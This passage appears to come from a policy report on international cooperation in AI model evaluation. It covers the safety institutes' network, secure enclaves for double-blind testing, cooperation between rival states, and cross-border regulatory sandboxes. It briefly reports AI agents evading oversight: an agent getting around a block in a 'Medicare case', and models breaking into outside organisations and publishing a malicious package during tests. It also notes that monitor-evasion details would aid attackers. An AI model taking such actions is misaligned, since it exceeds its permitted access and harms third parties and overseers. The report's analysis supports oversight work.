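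Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores as well. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This error alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. An institute that corrected the name without reporting the change would get a better score on what looked like the same benchmark. Seah and colleagues suggest examining such cases and considering whether to exclude them.

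### Who ran the tests and who supplied the languages

Seventy people signed the report on agents, 23 of them from Singapore and the UK. The division of labour was even more uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's role in all three exercises. Singapore and the UK led part of every exercise and ran models in every one. The paper records no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Kenya scored the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and the reviewers scored them under Singapore's framework.

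Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute a great deal in this way and still be unable to run an evaluation of its own. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. They also point out that the judge models in the exercise on agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring tools. They concede that they can't tell from the records whether the division of labour caused the problem, or whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. The multilingual exercise gives more reason to doubt that the division of labour was the cause, because the judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leads and ran its own tests.

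Accuracy is a stronger reason to let more members run models. In the pilot, the institutes discovered the faulty settings on GSM8K because three teams had run the same test and got different scores. In the multilingual exercise and the leakage and fraud tests, most of the main results came from one institute's runs. This was efficient, and it let the Network cover many more languages than any member could have alone. It also eased the free-rider problem, since each institute had a job that the others could not easily do. But if Singapore had made another parsing error, an institute that saw only the finished answers might never have noticed.

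### From exercises to written guidance

At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and changed its mandate to focus on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK became Network Coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported. In some ways the members had already been focusing on measurement, since all three exercises treated the models' scores as less important than the testing method.

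Two months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what the members agreed on. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it. They should report their methods and choices in enough detail for others to repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty, and check transcripts for faults even when money is short. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Most of these points correspond to something that had gone wrong, or nearly had, in the exercises.

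The members and the companies they consulted had not settled whether an evaluation should always start from a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm, or how much freedom a standard report template should allow. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, but had not agreed on how to do so.

The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. To keep results comparable, evaluators should always score answers the same way. They may vary the prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out how much each one can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. By this standard, the three institutes in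 the pilot could prompt the model differently on SQuAD2.0 if they disclosed it, but their inconsistent parsing on GSM8K was an error. Evaluators should also check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample, a recommendation that reflects the problems with judge models in both later exercises.

The guidance doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. The Network says many of the same practices apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for the special difficulties. The guidance deals largely with what models can do, reflecting the narrower focus adopted in San Diego. An evaluator who wanted to know whether an agent would get around a block, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case, would need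 other methods.

Members have published separately on some of the gaps. According to AISI, the French institute wrote about testing with limited resources. It advises evaluators to decide first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. After Seoul, the members planned to work on further best practices, especially for agents. That work may not yet draw on a new joint exercise, as Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026.

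### Working in pairs

Pairs of countries have done some of the follow-up work. After the exercise on agents showed that they can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, the Singaporean and Korean institutes studied this problem together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and looked for five kinds of leak, including failures to recognise that something is a password or that a message is going outside the company. Two institutes can agree on definitions faster than nine, but fewer governments then support the result.

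The British and American institutes have gone further and tested models together before release. In late 2024 they examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and they published joint reports after each model came out. This required the developers to give both institutes early access, and the two governments to trust each other with findings about unreleased products. In the Network's pilot, by contrast, three teams repeated the same tests on a public model to see whether their results agreed. When a model is unreleased and time is short, it makes more sense for partners to divide up the risks they test for, but then each has to rely on the other's results, which it may not have reproduced. Joint testing also depends on who gets access first, and Washington has since asked to test models before Britain does.

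The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they agreed to regularly exchange information on the capabilities and emerging risks of the most advanced models and on ways to evaluate them, and to work on compatible security standards. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but this does not commit either country to joint testing.

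For sensitive reporting, the two governments will use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to it, so France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU would not receive such a report through this route, even though their institutes work with the British and Canadian ones on methods. Restricting these reports is understandable because a detailed finding about how a model can attack computer networks is useful to an attacker.

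Members of the Network have pooled their methods, code, translations and staff time, along with some results, but they often withheld the names of the models they tested. Vij and colleagues named the two models in the multilingual exercise but did not say which model got which score, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs. Withholding this information made publication easier, but it meant readers could not use the results to choose the safer model.

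The members chose models whose weights were already public, which avoided most of the difficulty of sharing weights. Evaluators of the most advanced systems often cannot do this, and the members have not pooled the weights of closed models. They also have not pooled decisions about release. A member that finds a serious weakness in a joint test can tell the developer and its partners, but the Network has no power to delay the model or make another government act.

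## How can a shared facility test a model without exposing it?

A developer that won't hand over its weights can still let foreign institutes test its model, but every arrangement puts someone's secrets at risk. The developer wants to protect the weights and the code that runs them. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) says that even the size of the weights can be sensitive.

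The evaluator wants to keep its questions out of the developer's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

The results can also be dangerous, for instance if they include a model's correct answer to a question about nerve agents. In a joint test, an institute may want to keep such results from the other institutes as well as the public.

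### What each form of access reveals

In the simplest form of access, the evaluator sends the model questions over the internet, as a customer would. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer can read the questions, and the evaluator has to rely on a contract or a promise that the developer won't log them. The evaluator also sees only what the public product does, so if the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter stopped it.

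Switching the filters off removes that doubt, but the developer must then trust the evaluator with a more dangerous system. Developers have mostly granted such access voluntarily and to few organisations. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the British and American institutes in 2025 to test and strengthen safeguards, and refers to the "deep system access" that developers provided.

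Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can also examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), which may reveal a capability that its answers don't show. But the questions still pass through the developer's machines, and the developer decides who comes in. Trask and colleagues note that access to the weights tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. A foreign official would probably find such access harder to get.

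A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer loads its weights, the evaluator loads its questions, and the enclave releases only the result they agreed to share.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the special chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the test itself, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the stated result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But the developer normally still sees the questions, and producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation.

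| Form of access | What it protects | What the evaluator can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Weights; questions only by promise | How the public product behaves | Little money, but shallow results |
| Remote queries with safeguards off | Weights; questions only by promise | What the model can do without its filters | The developer must trust the evaluator with a more dangerous system |
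| Testing on the developer's premises | Weights, under supervision; questions only by promise | Possibly the model's internal workings | Vetting, travel and dependence on the developer |
| Weights inside an enclave | Weights and questions | Whatever the parties agree to release | Some extra computing and a lot of negotiation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | That a particular model gave a particular result | Far too slow for large models at present |

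Institutes in different countries may mean different things when they say they had "access" to a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British think tank RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. This would help governments that want to use each other's results, because a clean result from remote queries is much weaker evidence than one from an evaluator who examined the model's activations. The report also warns against letting security concerns block safety-critical tests.

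### Three states test one model

Suppose institutes from three states want to test one developer's closed model, which has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each institute brings 200 secret questions, 50 in each of four areas of risk. All four parties agree that the only output will be twelve numbers, the counts of unsafe answers to each institute's questions in each area. This invented example follows the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe.

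The developer first publishes a mock model that takes the same inputs as the real one, so the institutes can write and try out their test code. One party then rents a suitable machine from a cloud company and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off, but it can't look inside.

The next step is attestation, in which the chip proves what software it is running. The manufacturer burned secret numbers into the chip for signing messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes and sends it to all four parties.

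Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If the software is open source and always compiles to exactly the same file, any institute can compile it independently and compare the hashes, so one honest institute is enough to expose a substitution.

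The signed report also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with this key, and only while it runs the software the parties have checked. The developer sends its weights and the institutes send their questions, all encrypted with this key. The enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory with a separate temporary key, which the chip destroys when the enclave shuts down.

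The four parties must then approve the computation, but its code may be secret too. The developer's code reveals how it built the model, and an institute's scoring code reveals what the institute is looking for. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, a program that lets each party submit code with some lines blacked out. A companion tool confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The enclave runs the code once everyone has approved it.

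Finally, the enclave releases the twelve numbers and shuts down. Each number has 51 possible values, from 0 to 50, so the twelve can carry at most 12 × log₂ 51, or about 68 bits, which is less than nine bytes. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the weights fill 200 billion bytes, so an institute that rigged its code to leak them through the results would need more than 20 billion runs. But 68 bits are more than enough to reveal the exact number of parameters, so the developer still has to check the code and limit the number of runs.

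Limiting the output also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Network's 2024 pilot, three institutes traced a scoring fault by reading the model's full answers. An institute that received only twelve numbers could not do this. It could test its scoring code on the mock model beforehand, but a mock model may not make the same formatting errors as the real one. The developer could instead let each institute read the answers to its own questions, but the institutes would then learn much more about the model and would have to store any dangerous answers safely.

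### Whom each party must still trust

All four parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company could break the enclave's guarantees only by colluding with the manufacturer, and most customers can dismiss that possibility. A rival government of the United States might not be able to, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the leading chips of this kind, are all American. It would have to believe that no American agency had obtained the signing keys or a way around them.

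*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test separately on chips from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the chip it trusts. But this puts the weights and questions inside every chip, and a single faulty chip can leak them. The developer would have to accept a greater risk to its weights to make the result more convincing to a suspicious government.

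The parties also have to trust that the software and hardware are free of serious flaws. Schnabl and colleagues list several known attacks on enclaves, including side channels, which infer secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes. Mistakes in the surrounding software may be a more common problem. When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI, it found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers get around the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Most safety institutes have far fewer engineers to prevent such mistakes than Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

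The institutes have to trust the developer to load the right model. An enclave can record the fingerprint of the weights it tested, but this doesn't show whether the developer later sells the same model. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the fingerprint and the result in a public log. Customers would then use the model through another enclave, which would start only if the fingerprint matched. This would verify that customers get the tested model, but the developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves. It also wouldn't cover an internal system like the agent in the Medicare case.

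Each institute also has to trust the others' questions. If one reports 30 unsafe answers out of 50, the other two can't check whether its questions were fair, because the questions are secret from them too. They could agree beforehand on how to write and review questions, or each could show the others sample questions that it doesn't use in the test.

The parties themselves have to decide what the chip should compute. *Auditor in a Box*, a proposal to put a trusted AI model in the enclave as a neutral auditor, points out that two parties always have to agree on what the box should do and what happens when it is wrong. This applies equally to an evaluator working with a friendly developer and to two hostile states.

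### What the trials have shown

The first practical trial across two organisations was very small. In 2024, UK AISI and Anthropic used PySyft in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud to test GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's own, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Loading the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Participants with real secrets to protect would presumably take much longer to agree on a test.

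Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of a cruder set-up in 2025. They ran a compressed version of a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens per second at 12 cents per 100,000. The enclave set-up was about 48 times as expensive mostly because it had no GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The compressed model also scored lower on a test of general knowledge, 51.4 percent against 58.9, partly because of the compression. An institute that tested a compressed model could therefore underestimate what the full one can do.

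Newer chips have removed much of this penalty. In June 2026, McCann-Sayles and Verma described a trial by the think tank Pour Demain, which ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight GPUs. Evaluators could examine the model's activations with a tool from UK AISI. Encryption increased running time by about 7 percent in ordinary use and about 33 percent with the tool attached.

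Most of the slowdown came from sending instructions to the GPU one at a time, not from the tool itself. Normally, a GPU replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send each instruction separately, and encryption adds a delay each time. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could avoid part of this delay. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the trial, so an independent measurement would be useful. Even so, a third more running time is a minor drawback compared with having no access to the activations.

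Letting evaluators look inside a model also creates a new way for it to leak, because activations reveal much more than a score does. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard interface through which evaluators could request particular internal signals but never the raw weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information they could take away.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials in which both the developer and the evaluator had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first "double-blind" evaluations of a proprietary model of this class. In one trial, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model. In the other,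 Singapore AISI used its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

Of the trials, this one came closest to a shared facility, because a government institute tested a foreign company's closed model without either side handing over its secrets. The protection was weaker than in the three-state example. Google developed the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that checked the chip's signed report. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not have all the code inspected or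 checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted these weaknesses, but a rival government probably wouldn't.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and say that legal agreements and code review now hold such tests back more than computing power does. Flash Lite is a small model that fitted on one GPU, and the largest models will need enclaves that span many machines. The team's report describes the set-up but gives no scores, so the trials are good evidence that organisations will agree to such a test but don't yet show what it can find.

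Nobody has reported a comparable trial with zero-knowledge proofs. Schnabl and colleagues mention one system that produces such proofs for a model's outputs, but say it is orders of magnitude slower. For now, proofs may be more useful for narrow claims about small models than for a full safety test.

### Which tests can rivals share?

An enclave can hide questions and weights, but rivals who design tests together still have to talk to each other. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four dangers of such cooperation: it might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They judged that common protocols and verification research were easier for rivals to share than infrastructure or evaluations.

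Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Two rivals could agree on the definition of an incident, for example, without revealing any incidents. Enclave software is used for verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as a claim that a reported test result is genuine. Rivals could develop this software together without testing each other's models, but one side might plant a hidden flaw that later let it fake a result. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest working in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

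Verification has been compared to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The twelve numbers in the three-state example are similar because the parties decide in advance how much detail the others will see.

The danger of sharing evaluations depends on their subject. Tests for false or biased content give away little, and tests in many languages need foreign partners. A joint test of cyberattacks could require each side to reveal what it knows about weaknesses in its own networks. Bucknall and colleagues also warn about elicitation, the techniques that evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. For example, the simple instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' answers, and developers later built it into some products. A rival that learned such a technique could use it to improve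 its own model.

Tests of the systems that monitor and control AI models may be a good compromise. Bucknall and colleagues think these tests don't carry the same risks as direct tests of the models, and they are more relevant to cases like the Medicare breach than tests for bias are. The details would still need careful handling, because a full account of how an agent got past a monitor would help anyone trying to do the same.

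Their ranking covers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, as they acknowledge. The tests that are safest to share could therefore be the least useful. Two rivals might spend years testing together for biased answers in English and Mandarin and learn nothing about whether the other's agents could break into a power grid. An enclave makes the more sensitive tests somewhat easier to share, because neither side has to show its questions. The parties could also limit what the result reveals by releasing only a pass or fail.

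### Who would run the facility?

Any party can rent an enclave from a cloud company, so testers don't need a special building. Enclaves aren't very expensive to develop, either. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclave testing, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. But someone still has to choose the tests, approve the code and settle disputes. The main proposals for doing this jointly differ greatly in ambition.

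Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed an organisation that would include AI developers and independent evaluators, coordinate tests and produce standards. They argued that existing evaluators were too few, too similar and not independent enough, and that nobody was directing their work to where it was most needed. The consortium would delegate tests to evaluators, so it could use their staff and would not need a central site. The plan was to seek funding after consulting the parties and writing a final proposal.

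The developers' membership is the plan's main weakness. They have the models and much of the expertise, so a consortium without them might have little to test. But if they help pay for it or choose the tests, outsiders will doubt its findings. Enclaves could help a little by letting evaluators keep their questions secret from the developers on the board.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, discusses a laboratory that several countries would set up together as an alternative to a single country's "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For the laboratory's governance, the paper draws on the example of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens under strict rules on entry and containment.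 It also discusses how to keep research secret and how to respond if the work reveals a threat to global security.

High-containment laboratories are a useful precedent for controlling entry and planning for accidents. They are less useful for deciding who owns the results, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the building. The largest obstacle is choosing a host country. The host could close the laboratory or seize the weights in a dispute, and the scientists would work under its laws. Countries would also have to decide whether funding buys a right to staff posts or to the laboratory's models. A facility that used enclaves would have less to seize, because it would keep no readable copy of the weights after each test.

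*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) goes much further and proposes that the two rivals develop models together. A leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge to form the lab, which would recruit the best researchers with the highest pay. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running AI models about equally. Goldstein and Salib don't say where the lab would be.

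They argue that a promise to share models isn't credible, because each country could secretly keep a better one. If the joint laboratory is always the best in the world, both countries can be confident that they have the most advanced AI. But either country could still use what its researchers learned at the laboratory to build something better in secret, and the other would need a way to detect this. The country with more computing power would also have to give up its lead. By the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues, the proposal carries nearly every risk, since it is meant to advance capabilities and to help the country that is behind catch up.

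## Can a testing zone cover several jurisdictions?

A testing zone is meant to settle legal matters in advance, such as which country's law applies if a test does damage. An enclave can't do this, though it can keep a developer's weights and a tester's questions secret. If the zone covers one country, that country's regulator can settle these matters with its own powers. If it covers several, their regulators have to agree, and none can promise more than its own law allows.

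### What the regulators have to agree on

Suppose French and German regulators jointly supervise a trial of an AI agent that pays invoices, built by a Canadian company. During the trial, the agent sends a Spanish firm's money to the wrong account.

The regulators must already have decided whether a Canadian company may enter the zone, and which of them supervises the trial and can stop it. The Spanish firm will want compensation. EU courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so Spanish law would probably govern the claim, even though Spain had no part in the trial. Investigators will want the agent's records, which may contain trade secrets and personal data. Even if the trial had gone well, Canada would have no duty to accept the result.

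In early December 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a recommendation about sandboxes for new products and services of all kinds. Under the recommendation, governments should set conditions on eligibility, liability and confidential information, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. Agreements on cross-border sandboxes should also specify how the authorities divide their responsibilities and which legal arrangements apply. These are sensible questions to raise, but governments still have to answer them, and the recommendation isn't binding. Divissenko (2026) is more optimistic about the European Commission's original proposal in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, and sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

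### Joint sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act originally required each EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed this deadline to August 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

EU member states can share a sandbox instead of each setting up their own. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* lets them create one jointly or join an existing one that gives them equivalent national coverage. According to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, an implementing regulation of November 2026 encourages joint sandboxes as a way to pool resources and apply the law more consistently.

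The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox for systems it supervises. These include systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, so the largest AI companies would probably qualify, although small firms get priority. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers to fine companies and inspect their premises, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A developer in this sandbox would therefore reveal its problems to the office that could later fine it.

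Any developer that meets the published criteria may apply to a sandbox. The regulator must decide within three months, and small firms usually pay nothing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The system must not already be on the market unless it has changed substantially, according to *ΕΕ* by the Greek business site newmoney. The developer and the regulator then agree on a plan that sets out the trial's aims, methods and time limit. If testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, the regulator can suspend or end the trial, and must inform the AI Office.

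The developer remains liable for any damage to third parties. But if it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaching the AI Act. This is a partial safe harbour, because it removes one risk of being open with a regulator but not the risk of lawsuits or bad publicity. This protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. A developer could still face a data-protection fine if the data-protection authority wasn't involved. The EU's data-protection bodies asked for the law to make their role explicit, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

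When a trial ends, the regulator writes an exit report that the developer can use as evidence of compliance. Authorities elsewhere in the EU must take the report "positively into account", and under Article 58 participation in a sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU. This is less than full mutual recognition, because a Portuguese authority must consider a Spanish exit report but doesn't have to find that the system complies.

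Other governments may not learn much from the report either. The Commission and the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, can read it only if the developer agrees. National authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, on incidents and lessons learned. These will help other regulators improve their sandboxes, but they come too late to warn anyone about a dangerous agent.

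*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites the latest available survey, from August 2025, in which Spain's sandbox was the only one operating among the 27 member states. Others may have opened since. Spain's began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published in December 2025. But Spain's sandbox is national, so it is weak evidence about joint supervision.

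The new dates also leave some developers little time to test. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to admit a developer, the developer will have only one month in the sandbox before those rules apply.

Marcelin warns that developers might choose the least strict sandbox. The promise of equal legal effects could make this worse, because a developer could test under a lenient regulator and use the exit report everywhere. Joint sandboxes would reduce the temptation by giving several countries the same supervisor. The implementing regulation helps too, but Article 58 requires the Commission to leave national authorities some flexibility, so differences will remain.

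### Places to test without legal protection

Companies can also test in several countries without asking for any rule to be relaxed. The EU funds four networks of test sites, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for AI in healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. Each network covers several countries, and they began work in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million. They offer equipment, realistic settings and expert help. They can't protect a company from a fine, but under Article 58, regulators should direct sandbox participants to them where relevant. A facility can then run the test while regulators handle the legal questions through the sandbox.

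Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, matches organisations that use generative AI with specialist testers. In the pilot that preceded it, 16 testing firms examined applications from 17 organisations. The sandbox mainly offers technical help, so foreign companies can join easily, without their home regulators' agreement. But for the same reason, a good result doesn't give a company any legal rights in another country.

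### What happened when financial regulators tried it

The financial sector has already tried to run sandbox tests across borders. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of financial regulators and observers, started a pilot in January 2019 and a full round in October 2020.

| | Pilot | Full round |
|---|---|---|
| Participating regulators | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms chosen to draft test plans | 8 | 9 |
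| Live tests | 0 | 2 |

GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) explains why the pilot failed. The regulators had assumed that everyone knew what "cross-border testing" meant. Some firms wanted to try a product in several markets, but others just wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator. Firms had to apply to each regulator separately, and some filed as many as 14 applications. They often didn't know what each regulator was responsible for, so they asked some regulators for help with products that those regulators didn't oversee.

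The eight chosen firms then spent about six months on their test plans, but none produced a plan that satisfied every regulator involved. Some products weren't ready. Several firms sold software that helps banks comply with regulations. To enter a foreign sandbox, these firms first needed a regulated financial company there as a partner, and they had trouble finding one.

For the full round, GFIN defined the term, created a single application form, published a guide to each regulator's services, and gave each firm a lead regulator as its contact. A shared template let firms write one test plan for all their chosen countries. These changes saved a lot of paperwork. But the regulators kept their own admission criteria. Some accepted unauthorised firms, for example, while others required authorisation. The regulators had said from the outset that they would not harmonise their rules.

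When countries keep separate criteria, a firm's chance of satisfying all of their regulators falls quickly as the number of countries grows. If a firm had an 80 percent chance of satisfying each regulator, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 51 percent chance of satisfying all of three regulators and a 26 percent chance of satisfying all of six. The five most popular regulators alone received 123 requests from the 38 applicants, an average of more than three per applicant. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) is inconsistent about how strict the rule was. Its summary says that firms had to meet the criteria of every regulator they applied to, but a later chapter says that meeting the criteria of more than one was enough.

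Of the nine firms that reached the planning stage, two ran a live test. The rest withdrew or couldn't get the regulators to agree to their plans (GFIN reports six such firms, although its other figures imply seven). The regulators had also underestimated their own workload, and the pandemic ruled out meetings in person. GFIN thinks agreeing beforehand on staffing, confidentiality and terms of engagement could have prevented delays.

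One of the two live tests crossed only provincial borders. Regulators from Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec tried a tool from the Canadian company Bedrock AI that searches corporate filings for signs of misconduct. In the other, the Polish company BR-AG developed a template for sustainability reports with regulators from Lithuania, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Bermuda. This was the only live test across national borders in the two rounds, which received 82 applications.

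The regulators were pleased with both products, and said that Bedrock AI's tool did in seconds what would take an expert several hours. But they hadn't fully settled how to judge success before the tests began, so their praise is weak evidence. Both products help regulators supervise companies, and neither handles customers' money. A joint zone for AI agents would put outsiders at more risk, and GFIN's experience offers little guidance on managing that risk.

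A joint sandbox inside the EU should have an easier time than GFIN did, because its members apply the same AI Act. If Singapore or the United States joined as well, the regulators would again have to reconcile different laws.

### One audit for five regulators

Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by sharing evidence but making their own decisions. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States do this through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which has been fully in operation since 2017. The five regulators authorise private companies to audit medical device manufacturers and jointly supervise these auditors.

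An auditor examines how a manufacturer designs, makes and monitors its devices, checking it against the international standard ISO 13485 and then against the additional requirements of each participating country where it sells. The auditor returns every year and repeats the full audit every third year. A manufacturer that sells in all five countries can therefore have one team audit it instead of undergoing up to five separate routine inspections.

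Each regulator then decides how to use the audit. Canada requires a certificate from the program for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the audit in place of its own routine inspections, but it can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem, and decides for itself whether a device may be sold. This freedom makes the program easier for regulators to join than GFIN's scheme was. They can keep different criteria, because the auditor checks the common requirements once and then checks the national ones.

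The program also requires auditors to notify the regulators within five working days if they find a public health threat or especially serious failings. The manufacturer can't prevent this, even though it chooses and pays the auditor.

An equivalent for AI would be harder to build. The Network has written guidance on automated evaluation, but it hasn't set a standard that models must meet, as manufacturers' procedures must meet ISO 13485. A model can also change much faster than a factory. It might be more practical to start with a single audit of how a developer tests its models and handles incidents. Several governments could use its report and still test the models as often as necessary.

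### When a test reaches outsiders

A zone's rules bind only those who have agreed to enter it. In 2026, several tests affected companies that had agreed to nothing.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the public learned of them.

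Models from Meta and Google also reached outside companies during tests run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. In August, the UK institute published a report on failures in its own test runs. Because these problems have affected developers, a private evaluator and a government body, moving tests from one to another is unlikely to prevent them. By late November, the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

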